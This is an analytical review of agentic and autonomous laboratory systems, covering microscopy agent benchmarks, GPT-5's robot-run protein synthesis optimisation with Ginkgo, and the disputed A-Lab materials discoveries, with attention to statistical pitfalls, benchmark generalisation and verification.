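Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, tested agents on an X-ray microscope made by their employer, Zeiss. The samples were not biological, but the study shows the limits of benchmarks more clearly than the biological work does.

The 105 configurations tested differed in the language model, the number of agents sharing the work, the reference material the agents could look up and other settings. The benchmark had 53 tests. Some required a single action, while others combined setup, imaging, analysis and a safe shutdown. Running every configuration once on every test would have taken 5,565 runs, but 1,949 were made, so at least about 65% of the combinations were never tried.

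Johnson and Abshire wanted to know whether a statistical model could predict the missing results. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether a run would pass. They measured its performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $s$ is the predicted score of a run, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{pass}} > s_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{pass}} = s_{\text{fail}})$$

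AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

The random forest's AUC was 0.78 for new configurations on tests already in the training data, but fell to 0.55 when the researchers held out whole tests. With an AUC of 0.55, it would rank about 55 of 100 pairs correctly, compared with 50 by chance.

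The higher figure probably came mostly from differences in difficulty between tests, since the identity of the test was the strongest predictor. Suppose half the runs are on an easy test with a pass rate of 80%, and half are on a hard test with a pass rate of 20%. A predictor that gives every run of the easy test the same higher score has an AUC of 0.80, even though it ignores the agent and so can't help anyone choose one. If each passing run is paired with each failing run, the passing run is from the easy test and the failing run is from the hard one in 64% of pairs. In another 32%, both runs are from the same test and get the same score. These ties count as half, which adds 0.16.

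The result for logistic regression, a simpler method, doesn't fit this explanation well. It should also be able to learn how hard each test is, but its AUC was only 0.54 even on familiar tests. Perhaps the penalty that Johnson and Abshire used to keep its coefficients small was too strong.

An AUC of 0.55 is also consistent with some agents being better than others. If half the configurations passed 55% of their runs on every test and the other half passed 45%, a predictor that perfectly identified the better half would still have an AUC of only 0.55. The random forest had no information about a held-out task, such as whether it required image analysis. Johnson and Abshire suggest adding such information. Comparing configurations within each held-out test would also help, so that differences in difficulty don't hide differences between agents.

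The language models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Newer models may well pass more of the hard tests, but a laboratory would still need to check whether their scores predict performance on its own task. The study also mixed simulator runs with runs on several microscopes, and the software changed while it was under way, so some apparent differences between configurations may have other causes.

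### What a benchmark can still do

Johnson and Abshire conclude that their benchmark is useful for qualification, regression testing, diagnosis and direct comparison. Qualification checks that a system performs a defined task to a stated standard before anyone uses it for that task. Regression testing repeats old tests after a software change to check that nothing has stopped working. All four uses concern tasks already in the benchmark.

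Almost every working configuration passed many of the single-action tests, so those tests can't show which agent is best. They are still useful for qualification, because an agent that can't move the stage correctly should not run an experiment. A biologist who wants an agent to film dividing cells would need tests of that job, preferably on the same microscope and with similar cells.

The pass rate also combines different kinds of failure. The two-agent systems, in which a supervisor made a plan and delegated it to a worker, more often exceeded limits on time, model calls or tool calls. Single agents more often completed the task without using the expected tool or following the expected steps. They also used up to 10,000 fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per test, with similar pass rates.

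An agent that keeps imaging living cells after it has what it needs adds to their light dose. An agent that skips a step may still get the right answer, or it may have left out a focus check that matters only when the focus has drifted. The benchmark counted a run as failed if it broke any requirement, but it recorded the result of each check separately. Johnson and Abshire recommend reporting scientific correctness, adherence to the expected steps and efficiency separately.

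The researchers could use their logs to find the causes of failures as well as count them. For each run, the software recorded the tool calls, errors and files created, along with every passage the agent retrieved from its reference library, 49,109 retrievals in all. The researchers found obsolete instructions and mentions of tools that no longer existed. They also found that single agents were retrieving advice on delegating work.

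Deleting the passages associated with failure did not consistently improve performance. A troubleshooting guide, for example, would probably appear in many failed runs because agents look it up after something goes wrong. An agent without a library did about as well on the 53 tests as the best agent with one.

### Tested tools and improvised code

Johnson and Abshire also gave the agents five tasks outside the original benchmark. One was to measure a plastic cube, and another was to count the pores inside it wider than 1 millimetre. The agents moved the stage and calculated magnification by calling fixed tools that used the microscope's calibration. To find the pores, they wrote new Python code during the run, and this was the least reliable step across three repeats.

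Three repeats give only weak evidence of the size of the difference. Even three successes out of three would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%. But there is good reason to expect a difference, because researchers can test a fixed tool once on samples with known answers and then reuse it, while new code may contain a new mistake each time. Johnson and Abshire recommend turning repeated analyses into tested tools and keeping improvised code for new analyses. *AEcroscopyWave* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which an agent can run whole procedures that people have already validated.

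An agent limited to a fixed set of tools can still choose the wrong one. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), the agent at first needed permission for its actions and later worked more independently. In the later run, it used a gradual ramp to reach the amplitude for shaking the microscope's tip, which made each shake far longer than planned, and an operator corrected it. Ramping was one of the agent's available actions, so a list of permitted commands alone would not have prevented the error.

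The pore test also shows how a benchmark can pass a wrong analysis. The numerical check required only that the agent save the correct count, which was five. An agent that missed one pore and counted a speck of noise as a pore would pass this check. Checking the position of each pore would catch this error.

### Half the positive cases missed

Agentic-J, an agent for analysing biological images, shows how a good overall score can hide a serious weakness. A microscope controller could use the same kind of analysis to decide what to image next, though Agentic-J does not control a microscope itself. In *Agentic-J*, Johanns, Moor and colleagues (2026) tested the agent on images of cells infected with the parasite *Leishmania major*, to see whether parasites in dying cells multiplied at a different rate from those in other cells.

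Experts had outlined 45 parasites in the last frame of a film of the living cells. The dish was then taken off the microscope for a stain that marks the nuclei of dying cells, so the image taken after staining was slightly shifted. The agent wrote code to align the two images, match each parasite to a nucleus and decide whether that nucleus was dying.

| | Expert: dying cell | Expert: not dying |
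|---|---|---|
| Agent: dying cell | 5 | 0 |
| Agent: not dying, or no nucleus found | 5 | 35 |

The agent classified 40 of 45 parasites correctly, an accuracy of 88.9%. It got every negative case right (100% specificity) but found only five of the ten parasites in dying cells (50% sensitivity, or recall). Code that labelled every parasite "not dying" would have found none of these ten and still had an accuracy of 77.8%. With only ten positive cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from about 24% to 76%.

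The accuracy figure includes credit for at least two parasites that the agent never classified. The agent could not match seven parasites to a nucleus, and at most five of these were counted as wrong, so the rest must be among the 40 "correct" answers.

Most of the misses were parasites without a matching nucleus. The code accepted a nucleus only if it contained the parasite or lay within 50 pixels (about 16 micrometres) of it. Johanns and colleagues suggest that this limit may have been too strict and that the chemical treatment before staining may have deformed the cells in ways the alignment could not correct. If dying cells deform more than healthy ones, the limit would exclude them more often.

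The agent left the seven unmatched parasites out of its statistics. Its comparison of the two groups still agreed with the experts', with p-values of 0.016 and 0.015. But the same analysis would be misleading about the share of parasites in dying cells, giving 5 out of 38, or 13%, while the experts' labels give 22%.

The agent reported the problem in its written record, warning that some parasites might have no assigned nucleus and needed review, and that its stain threshold might not match expert judgement. A user who followed this advice would look in the right place. The agent could not have calculated its own sensitivity, because that required the experts' labels. A separate automated audit passed the project for listing its limitations, but it checked how well the analysis was documented, not whether the labels were right.

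This was one analysis of one field of view. Language models can write different code each time, and Johanns and colleagues plan to measure how much the results vary between runs.

### Stopping on the basis of a text summary

In the parasite study, a person could still check the images before drawing a conclusion. In *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*, Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the agent itself decided when it had enough data. The sample was a ceramic, but an agent running a biological experiment could make the same kind of decision.

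The microscope touches a surface with a sharp tip, applies a voltage and measures how the surface moves. A voltage can reverse the ceramic's electrical polarisation, and areas polarised the same way are called domains. The researchers asked the agent how the local arrangement of domains affects this reversal.

The agent made three maps from an initial scan, showing polarisation, closeness to a domain wall (the boundary between two domains) and local variation in the signal. A decision step then selected which map to use for the next measurement, and fixed software picked the exact point. The agent stopped after 13 measurements, at the 14th of a maximum of 25 decisions.

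The deciding step received a text summary, not the images. According to the summary, the measurements covered low, middle and high values on all three maps, and new measurements had become less novel, meaning closer to earlier ones in their map values. The average distance fell from 0.41 for the first three to 0.12 for the last three.

An error in the summary could therefore end the experiment too early. If the agent's code mistook a scratch for a domain wall, the summary would show good coverage of domain walls, and the deciding step would have no image to check it against. The system also maps places to avoid, such as scratches, but that map can be wrong too. Noise in the maps could instead prolong the experiment by making similar places look different, so that the agent might keep measuring for little benefit.

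When Slautin and colleagues repeated the analysis four times on one image, the maps of closeness to domain walls had an average correlation of only 0.40 between runs, and the correlation for the combined scores was 0.02. The features identified as important were largely the same across runs, but their mapped locations differed.

Even a correct summary that novelty fell can mislead, because the agent's own choices caused part of the fall. For its 11th measurement, the agent repeated its 10th request, and the software picked a point only about half a micrometre away, with almost identical map values. At the end, 98% of the measurable area was still more than five pixels from any measurement.

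The agent also tried three times to find a point with low polarisation far from a domain wall, but no measurable point in the frame had both properties. The coverage figures listed the two properties separately, so they could not show that the combination was absent. A table of how often each combination occurred might have saved up to three measurements. The agent correctly reported the missing comparison as a limitation.

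Slautin and colleagues saved the maps, summaries and reasons for each decision. They used the saved maps to reproduce the exact locations of 11 of the 13 measurements. This shows that the software mostly followed the maps as intended, but not that the maps were right. The same records would allow a more demanding test, in which researchers generate new maps from the original scan, recalculate the summary and check whether the agent still decides to stop.

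### Agents and living samples

Published tests of language-model agents that choose what to image in living cells appear to be scarce. The closest biological case is in *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026), which describes an agent running on a small computer in an incubator where a camera records fruit flies developing. The agent checked the equipment once a day and repaired software. A simple program, not the agent, triggered the camera every ten minutes.

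The researchers separated the two jobs after losing 51 hours of images during development. Someone had stopped a video service that the recording depended on, and nothing restarted the recording. In a later 26-day run, the camera kept working while the agent was logged out for 11 days. The run stored about 3,580 images, roughly 96% of the number expected. A separate service now sends a phone alert if the computer stops checking in, since an agent that has lost its connection can't report the fault.

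Fully automatic detection of the flies' development was not reliable enough, so a researcher selects the pupae by hand. Sadler and colleagues have not yet compared the resulting timings with expert scoring. The trial therefore provides good evidence that a camera can keep recording without the agent, but little evidence about whether an agent can make biological decisions.

More tests of agents at the microscope may follow. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* (August 2026) introduced a common way for agents to operate laboratory devices. Its early users include a microscopy group at the Janelia research campus. MBF Bioscience is testing agents with ScanImage, its software for laser-scanning microscopes.

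In an early trial at the biotechnology company Genentech, the agent Claude treated errors caused by foaming protein samples as software faults until researchers corrected it. When bubbles formed, it tried again in the same well, which made more bubbles, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the trials. With living samples, an agent that responded to a blurred image by taking another could similarly keep exposing a damaged cell to light.

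Language models are also too slow to respond to something as brief as a calcium spike. For fast operations, Anthropic has the agent write a script that then runs without it. According to noze, such a script at the quantum-computing company QuEra restored a laser's frequency in 695 of 700 trials. A biologist could test an agent's detection script by replaying old recordings, as Alvelid and colleagues did with their hand-written rules.

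## GPT-5 and Ginkgo's protein synthesis runs: errors carried from round to round

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds laboratory robots, announced that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 had designed tens of thousands of biochemical reactions, which Ginkgo's robots mixed and measured. GPT-5 used the results of each round to design the next, so a wrong measurement could misdirect later experiments.

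The reactions made protein without living cells, a process called cell-free protein synthesis. Each reaction combined lysate (the contents of broken-open *E. coli* bacteria), DNA encoding the protein, and reagents such as amino acids, salts and sugars. The protein was superfolder green fluorescent protein (sfGFP), which glows. A plate reader can use its brightness to estimate the titer, the grams of protein produced per litre of mixture. GPT-5's objective was the lowest cost per gram.

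*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six rounds over six months, called Steps 0 to 5.

| Step | Plates | Different recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any experimental data |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents, suggested by GPT-5 |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and lysate, internet access, data-analysis tools, the rival recipe |
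| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Grading of GPT-5's reasoning before the run |

Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527 recipes for these 480 plates, about 1,500 more than the sum of the rows. For the whole project, they report more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes.

### The $422 gram and its baseline

The rival recipe came from Michael Jewett's laboratory. In *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) tested 1,231 recipes in triplicate, using statistical design, a machine-learning tool and their own expertise. Their best recipe produced 2.4 grams per litre at $698 per gram, including lysate and DNA. The best recipe from the GPT-5 runs produced 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, which is 40% cheaper.

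The cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,280. Cheaper reagents account for only about $60 of the saving, and most of the rest came from using less lysate and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. But Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, so humans apparently chose these reductions. GPT-5 contributed by finding reagents that produced more protein from the smaller amounts.

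The $422 figure comes from four reactions that people ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. The titers had a standard deviation of 0.30, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly $365 to $500 per gram, all well below $698.

A larger uncertainty is that the two figures come from different laboratories. Smith and colleagues took the rival recipe's titer from the published work. When Olsen and colleagues re-ran nine older recipes in their own laboratory, one produced 1.0 grams per litre instead of the published 4.0, and another produced 1.1 instead of 0.7. A fairer comparison would run both recipes side by side with the same lysate.

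### What people did

Smith and colleagues write that human work in the laboratory was "primarily limited to" preparing, loading and unloading materials. Their own account and Ginkgo's interviews add several other tasks:

- People chose the problem, the protein and the objective.
- Ginkgo staff made the lysate, DNA, reagent stocks and protein standards, and monitored the robots remotely.
- They wrote all the robots' protocols and the software that checked GPT-5's designs.
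- During Step 0, they reformulated several stocks. GPT-5 had noted in its laboratory notebook that replicates on the same plate varied by more than 40%. Staff diluted some solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The median variation fell to 17%.
- They bought the commercially available reagents that GPT-5 had suggested.
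- Before Step 3, they switched to a new DNA design and improved the lysate. They also gave GPT-5 Olsen and colleagues' preprint.
- They retested promising recipes by hand in tubes.
- For Step 5, human experts wrote the criteria for grading GPT-5's reasoning.

GPT-5 decided what went into the wells, within limits that people had set, and nobody had to approve each recipe. People also changed the conditions between rounds.

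### What the software checked

Before a design could run, it had to pass checks written with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. The checks covered the plate layout, the number and placement of controls, the number of replicates, the reagents in stock and the volumes the robots could dispense. Smith and colleagues generated twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail.

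These rules check whether the robots can make a mixture, but not whether it is worth making. In Steps 0 to 2, a second language model playing a principal investigator also criticised and scored each design. There is little evidence that this review helped, because the best recipes came from both high- and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in Steps 3 and 4 without scoring.

Two flawed plates passed the rule checks. On one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells held more than the specified 20 microlitres. The team then added a rule against this. On the other, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. The wells received no reagents except glucose and ribose and produced no protein.

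Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes what may be the first of these incidents. GPT-5 included so many new reagents that it specified a negative volume of water. The staff ran the experiments anyway at a slightly larger total volume, which diluted every ingredient. The results would be misleading unless the decision log recorded the actual volume.

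The error rate of 0.4% (two bad plates out of 480) includes only the flaws that someone noticed after the run. A plate with no protein is hard to overlook. If the conversion error had halved one ingredient instead, the titers would have been believable, and GPT-5 would have treated them as valid data.

### How one bad measurement affects the next round

Suppose a dispenser adds too much magnesium to a mediocre recipe, and the extra magnesium happens to help.

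1. The wells glow 30% more brightly than they should.
2. The results file lists the recipe near the top, with the intended magnesium concentration instead of the actual one.
3. The model designs 20 variations on the recipe for the next round.
4. The dispenser now works properly, and the variations are all mediocre. But measurements vary, and with four wells each and 17% variation between wells, the best of 20 equally good recipes will look about 16% better than it is.
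5. The model takes this as support and designs more variations. Later data cluster around the original mistake, while a good recipe with an unlucky first reading may never get a second one.

The last step is also the source of the bias that Nie and colleagues proved for adaptively collected data.

A one-off fault like this wastes plates, but repeated measurement will eventually expose it. A persistent fault is harder to find. If a magnesium stock is at half its labelled strength, the best recipe in every round will list twice as much magnesium as the reactions received, and the error will appear only when another laboratory follows the recipe with a correct stock.

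Other faults affect a whole plate. Ginkgo's plates normally incubated for 20 hours, but some waited up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, and others had 6 hours with shaking. If extra time produces more protein, the recipes on a late plate all look good. Until Step 3, GPT-5 received only titers. From then on it also received the actual incubation times, reagent lot numbers, dispensing errors and control results, which gave it a chance to recognise such a plate.

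A change that coincides with a new round can also mislead people. Results improved greatly in Step 3, but the DNA, the lysate, GPT-5's tools and its access to the rival recipe all changed in that step. Re-running the best Step 2 recipes with the new DNA and lysate would show how much of the improvement came from the materials.

Clustering also makes it hard to tell which ingredient helps. In Step 5, recipes with spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median titer of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without. The confidence intervals are narrow, but GPT-5 did not add spermidine at random and may have put it mostly into recipes that were already good. Smith and colleagues say this explanation and several similar ones are plausible but need further experiments. A direct test would be to make the same recipes with and without spermidine on the same plate.

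### The best of a thousand equal recipes

Even when every instrument works properly, the highest result is probably an overestimate, as with the best of the five networks that Stepp and colleagues trained for each design. With thousands of recipes, the effect is larger. Suppose 1,000 recipes are equally good, and the laboratory measures each once with random noise of 10%. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overestimate is

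$$\text{expected overestimate} = m_n\,\sigma$$

where $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 1,000 draws, $m_n$ is 3.24, so the winner should look about 32% better than it is.

| Equally good recipes | One measurement each | Four measurements each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 8% |
| 100 | 25% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 19% |

Each recipe in the GPT-5 runs normally had four wells, so with 17% variation between wells, its average had a standard error of 8.5%. If all 7,809 recipes in Step 5 were equally good, the highest average would be expected to exceed the true value by about 32%.

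Real recipes differ in their true titers, which makes the problem smaller because the recipe that measures highest is usually better than average as well as helped by noise. If the true titers of 1,000 recipes have a standard deviation of 20% and the noise is 10%, the top recipe will look about 72% better than average but will really be about 58% better.

The simplest remedy is to measure the winning recipe again and use only the new result. The new measurement was not used to choose the recipe, so the selection does not inflate it. Averaging the old and new results would remove only half the overestimate.

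Smith and colleagues retested promising recipes, and the $422 figure comes from the new measurements in tubes. Picking the cheapest of at least six recipes tested this way introduces a smaller overestimate, probably no more than about 6% if the recipes were equally good and no others were considered. The three cheapest recipes cost $422, $425 and $430 per gram, and four tubes of each are too few to show which is really the cheapest.

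The recipes also ranked differently in tubes than in the small wells where the robots searched. In the wells, the $422 recipe produced only 0.29 grams per litre, while the $430 recipe produced 0.72. Oxygen reaches the mixture more easily in tubes, so results in wells only roughly predict results in tubes.

### Replicates, reference recipes and random positions

Replicates reduce random differences between wells, but they do not reduce an error that all the wells share. If all $r$ replicates of a recipe are on one plate, the variance of their average is

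$$\sigma_{\text{plate}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{well}}^2}{r}$$

Suppose results vary by 17% between wells on the same plate and by 10% between plates. Four wells on one plate give a standard error of 13%, and 16 wells on one plate give 11%. Four wells on four different plates give just under 10%, so spreading four replicates across plates reduces the error more than quadrupling the replicates on one plate.

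One of Smith and colleagues' results may illustrate this. In 384-well plates, the $430 recipe produced 0.72 grams per litre, with a standard deviation of 0.38 over eight replicates. The standard layout has four replicates per plate, so the eight wells probably came from two plates. If one plate averaged about 0.37 and the other about 1.07, the difference between plates alone would produce the reported spread, and the result would rest on two independent measurements. The reported 188% improvement over the rival recipe in these plates is therefore quite uncertain, especially since the rival's titer of about 0.25 is an estimate from a published graph.

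A reference recipe is a fixed mixture that the laboratory runs on every plate in every round. Suppose last round's best recipe produced 0.40 grams of protein per litre and the reference produced 0.20. This round, with a new lysate, the best recipe produces 0.50 and the reference 0.25. Each round's best recipe produced twice as much as the reference, so the apparent progress came from the lysate.

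Each of Ginkgo's plates had positive and negative controls and 45 wells of purified sfGFP in known amounts. The purified protein wells calibrate the plate reader, but they can't reveal weak lysate or a long incubation because their signal doesn't depend on synthesis. A reference recipe can reveal both problems, but it needs enough wells because any error in its average affects the results for every recipe on the plate.

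Even a well-measured reference corrects only for changes that affect all recipes alike. Olsen and colleagues had to readjust magnesium and phosphate for each new batch of lysate, so a batch may suit one recipe better than another. Checking this requires testing several leading recipes in more than one batch.

Randomising positions keeps differences within a plate, such as edge wells that may dry out faster, from consistently favouring particular recipes. On Ginkgo's plates, 56 of the 336 wells outside the columns for purified protein are at an edge. If edge wells read 20% too high, a recipe with all four replicates at the edge also reads 20% too high. With random placement, fewer than one recipe in a thousand has all four there, and the average recipe reads about 3% too high. The position effect then acts as noise, which replicates can reduce. Randomising positions does not correct for a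 bad batch of lysate, which affects every well.

### How much of the work was GPT-5's?

*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett told *Nature* the new recipe is "broadly similar" to his own and that it is hard to know how much his laboratory's work helped GPT-5. But he told *Scientific American* that the project was "a pretty big deal".

Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo and an author of the preprint, points out that GPT-5 had proposed one of the rival recipe's main savings before seeing that recipe. It suggested replacing expensive nucleotide triphosphates, building blocks for RNA, with cheaper monophosphates. This is evidence that GPT-5 could make useful chemical suggestions, but not that it invented the idea. Three of the nine older recipes that Olsen and colleagues re-ran already used monophosphates, and GPT-5 may have learned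 of them in training.

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, considers the models competent experimentalists. It also quotes Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a company developing AI for scientific reasoning, who argues that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people were needed for protocol improvements and reagent handling.

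"Autonomous" therefore fairly describes how the recipes were chosen within a round, but it is a less accurate description of the six-month project. The GPT-5 runs tested about 24 times as many recipes as Olsen and colleagues did, and another method might also have found a cheaper recipe with that many attempts. To measure GPT-5's contribution, researchers could give it and a standard optimisation program the same robots, materials, starting data and number of plates.

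Both companies had a financial interest in the result. They funded the work, and all the authors are their current or former employees. Ginkgo sells the robots and time on them, and its share price jumped on the announcement, according to *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs* (Buntz, 2026). It also sells an AI-optimised reagent mix in Ginkgo Bioworks' *CFPS Economy kit*, which it advertises as giving over 40% more protein per dollar than its own standard kit. The separate 40% saving is relative to the rival recipe.

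### Other proteins

GPT-5 optimised the production of one protein, sfGFP. Smith and colleagues then tried one of the leading recipes, which cost $466 per gram of sfGFP, on 12 other proteins. Six were visible on a standard gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Shetty told Buntz that "you get what you screen for", and expects other proteins to need further rounds of optimisation.

Some proteins are difficult to make with any recipe, so the count of six does not show whether the recipe is better or worse than the rival recipe for those proteins. Olsen and colleagues compared their recipe with an older high-yield one on 23 proteins. Theirs produced more of 11, about the same amount of 10 and less of 2, and its reagent cost per gram was lower for all 23. They also had researchers at two other institutions prepare their own lysate and reagents, and the sfGFP titers at the three sites agreed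 to within about 9%. Running the same tests on GPT-5's recipe and Olsen and colleagues' recipe side by side would show whether the advantage of GPT-5's recipe extends to other proteins and laboratories.

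## The Berkeley A-Lab: when the laboratory judges its own success

At the A-Lab, a materials laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots make inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates, and software decides whether each attempt has worked. Outside chemists publicly examined its mistakes compound by compound, and biology seems to have no example documented in as much detail.

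In Ginkgo's runs, the plate reader measured brightness as a proxy for the amount of protein. Interpreting the A-Lab's measurements is harder, because the software must use each measurement to identify the compound the robots made.

### From recipe to verdict

The laboratory starts with a target, a compound that calculations predict to be stable. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, describe the loop that follows:

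1. Models trained on published syntheses propose up to five sets of starting powders and a temperature.
2. Robots weigh, mix and heat the powders, then grind the product.
3. An instrument records the product's X-ray diffraction pattern.
4. Software identifies the compounds in the product and estimates the share of each by weight.
5. If the target makes up more than half, the search ends. Otherwise, an algorithm uses the compounds found in step 4 to choose another recipe, until no recipes remain.

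Diffraction works because the atoms in a crystal form a repeating arrangement, which scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles and produces a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend mainly on the spacing between layers of atoms, and their heights depend mainly on which atoms sit where. Software identifies a compound by comparing the measured peaks with those calculated for candidate structures.

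Different structures can fit the same pattern because a row of peaks holds less information than a three-dimensional crystal. Tin and antimony, for example, have 50 and 51 electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally. An ordered crystal, in which each element has its own positions, therefore gives nearly the same pattern as a disordered one, in which the two elements share positions at random.

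The A-Lab's software first uses a neural network to propose which compounds are present. A second program then performs a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of those compounds until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The usual measure of misfit is

$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i\,y_i^2}}$$

where $y_i$ is the measured intensity at each angle, $\hat{y}_i$ is the calculated one and $w_i$ is a weight, usually $1/y_i$.

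A low misfit does not prove the model is right. Suppose a scan has 5,000 points averaging 400 counts, and the misfit is 10%. The model also predicts a small peak, 200 counts high across ten points, where the measurement shows only a background of 100 counts. Including this error raises the misfit to just 11%. But if that peak distinguishes the ordered structure from the disordered one, its absence rules out the ordered structure.

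Szymanski and colleagues explain in a supplement that they trained the refinement program on eight patterns of a single compound, rewarding it for reducing the misfit. They then tested it on three mixtures of two known compounds, and it estimated the proportions reasonably well. The test is useful for judging how well the program measures compounds already known to be present, but it provides little evidence of whether the program can recognise that a new compound is absent.

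### Forty-one compounds in seventeen days

In November 2023, the team reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. People made two more by regrinding or reheating samples, bringing the total to 43. The A-Lab had tried 355 recipes, 37% of which produced their targets. The team called the compounds "novel" and said that, to its knowledge, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the targets.

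Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections online soon after publication. He then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a full analysis. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new. They found four kinds of problem among the 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes. Each of the other seven had made up less than half of its sample.

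| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to identify the compound or its purity | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| The prediction is an ordered version of a known disordered compound, with no evidence of ordering | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

Some compounds had several of these problems. Ba₂ZrSnO₆ had three, and its published fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of which were starting powders, so the robots had probably made a partly reacted mixture.

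The predicted ordered structure of Mg₃NiO₄ should produce a peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has none there. The atomic spacing matches that of a random mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides, which chemists have studied for years. Five other disputed compounds are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

In one case, better software would not have helped, because the peak that would confirm the ordered form of MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ lies at 9.3 degrees and the A-Lab's scans start at 10.

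The critique has limits too. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not claim their own fits are definitive. For many of the phosphates, they matched peaks to known compounds without publishing a full refinement. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that the A-Lab had not proved it made these compounds than for the claim that it had not made them.

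Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with additional data and argued that it confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could refine the patterns better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair answer to complaints about untidy fits, but it does not address the objection that some of the fits identified the wrong compound.

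### What the correction withdrew

*Nature* later published a correction, which *Chemical & Engineering News* reported in January 2026. The A-Lab team had refined the patterns again by hand, and reviewers had checked the work. *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) reports that the platform reached the right conclusion for 36 of 40 claimed successes and that the other four are inconclusive. The team removed a 41st compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had included it in the training data by mistake.

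| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%), with 4 inconclusive |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Meaning of "new" | "Novel", with no earlier reports for 52 targets | New to the prediction platform |

The team also withdrew the statement about the 52 targets and added a list of earlier reports on the same or related compounds. The team says readers had misinterpreted the original wording on novelty, but the phrase "novel materials" in the original title encouraged that interpretation. The new title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, omits the word "novel".

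The claim that the A-Lab made 36 compounds stands under the definition of success now stated in the corrected paper. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it. For each of the 36, they found that no satisfactory fit was possible without one of these two forms. Many of the samples also contain prominent by-products.

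Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this definition, because ordering can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties and because the disordered version is often already known. The choice of definition depends on the purpose. Making a powder with the right composition and basic structure is a reasonable success for software that proposes recipes, but it does not amount to discovering the predicted material.

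The correction therefore leaves the A-Lab with a respectable record of automated synthesis but no established discovery of a material new to science.

### Working robots and a wrong verdict

Even if the robots had weighed every powder correctly, held every furnace at the right temperature and recorded every diffraction pattern accurately, the software could still have misidentified the compound, and hardware checks would not have caught the error.

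A false success also ends the search for that target, so the laboratory would not normally make the sample again. Each new recipe adds another chance of a false success. The A-Lab tried about six recipes per target. If the software wrongly reported success for 5% of failed recipes, independently each time, it would eventually report success for about 26% of the targets that the laboratory could not make. If an ambiguous pattern causes the errors, they are not independent, and the software may give the same wrong answer for every recipe.

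The A-Lab's verdict on one target also affects its experiments on others. The laboratory keeps a shared list of reactions it has observed and skips recipes whose outcomes it infers from that list, which can cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%. The published list includes reactions that form KMn₃O₆ and Ba₂ZrSnO₆, two of the compounds that Leeman and colleagues dispute. If those identifications are wrong, the laboratory could skip a useful recipe, and nobody would see what it would have produced.

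People contributed to some of the disputed verdicts. When the automatic fit was poor, the researchers analysed the pattern by hand and sometimes replaced the ordered structure with a disordered one. Besides checking the fit, they needed to ask whether a known compound explained the pattern equally well.

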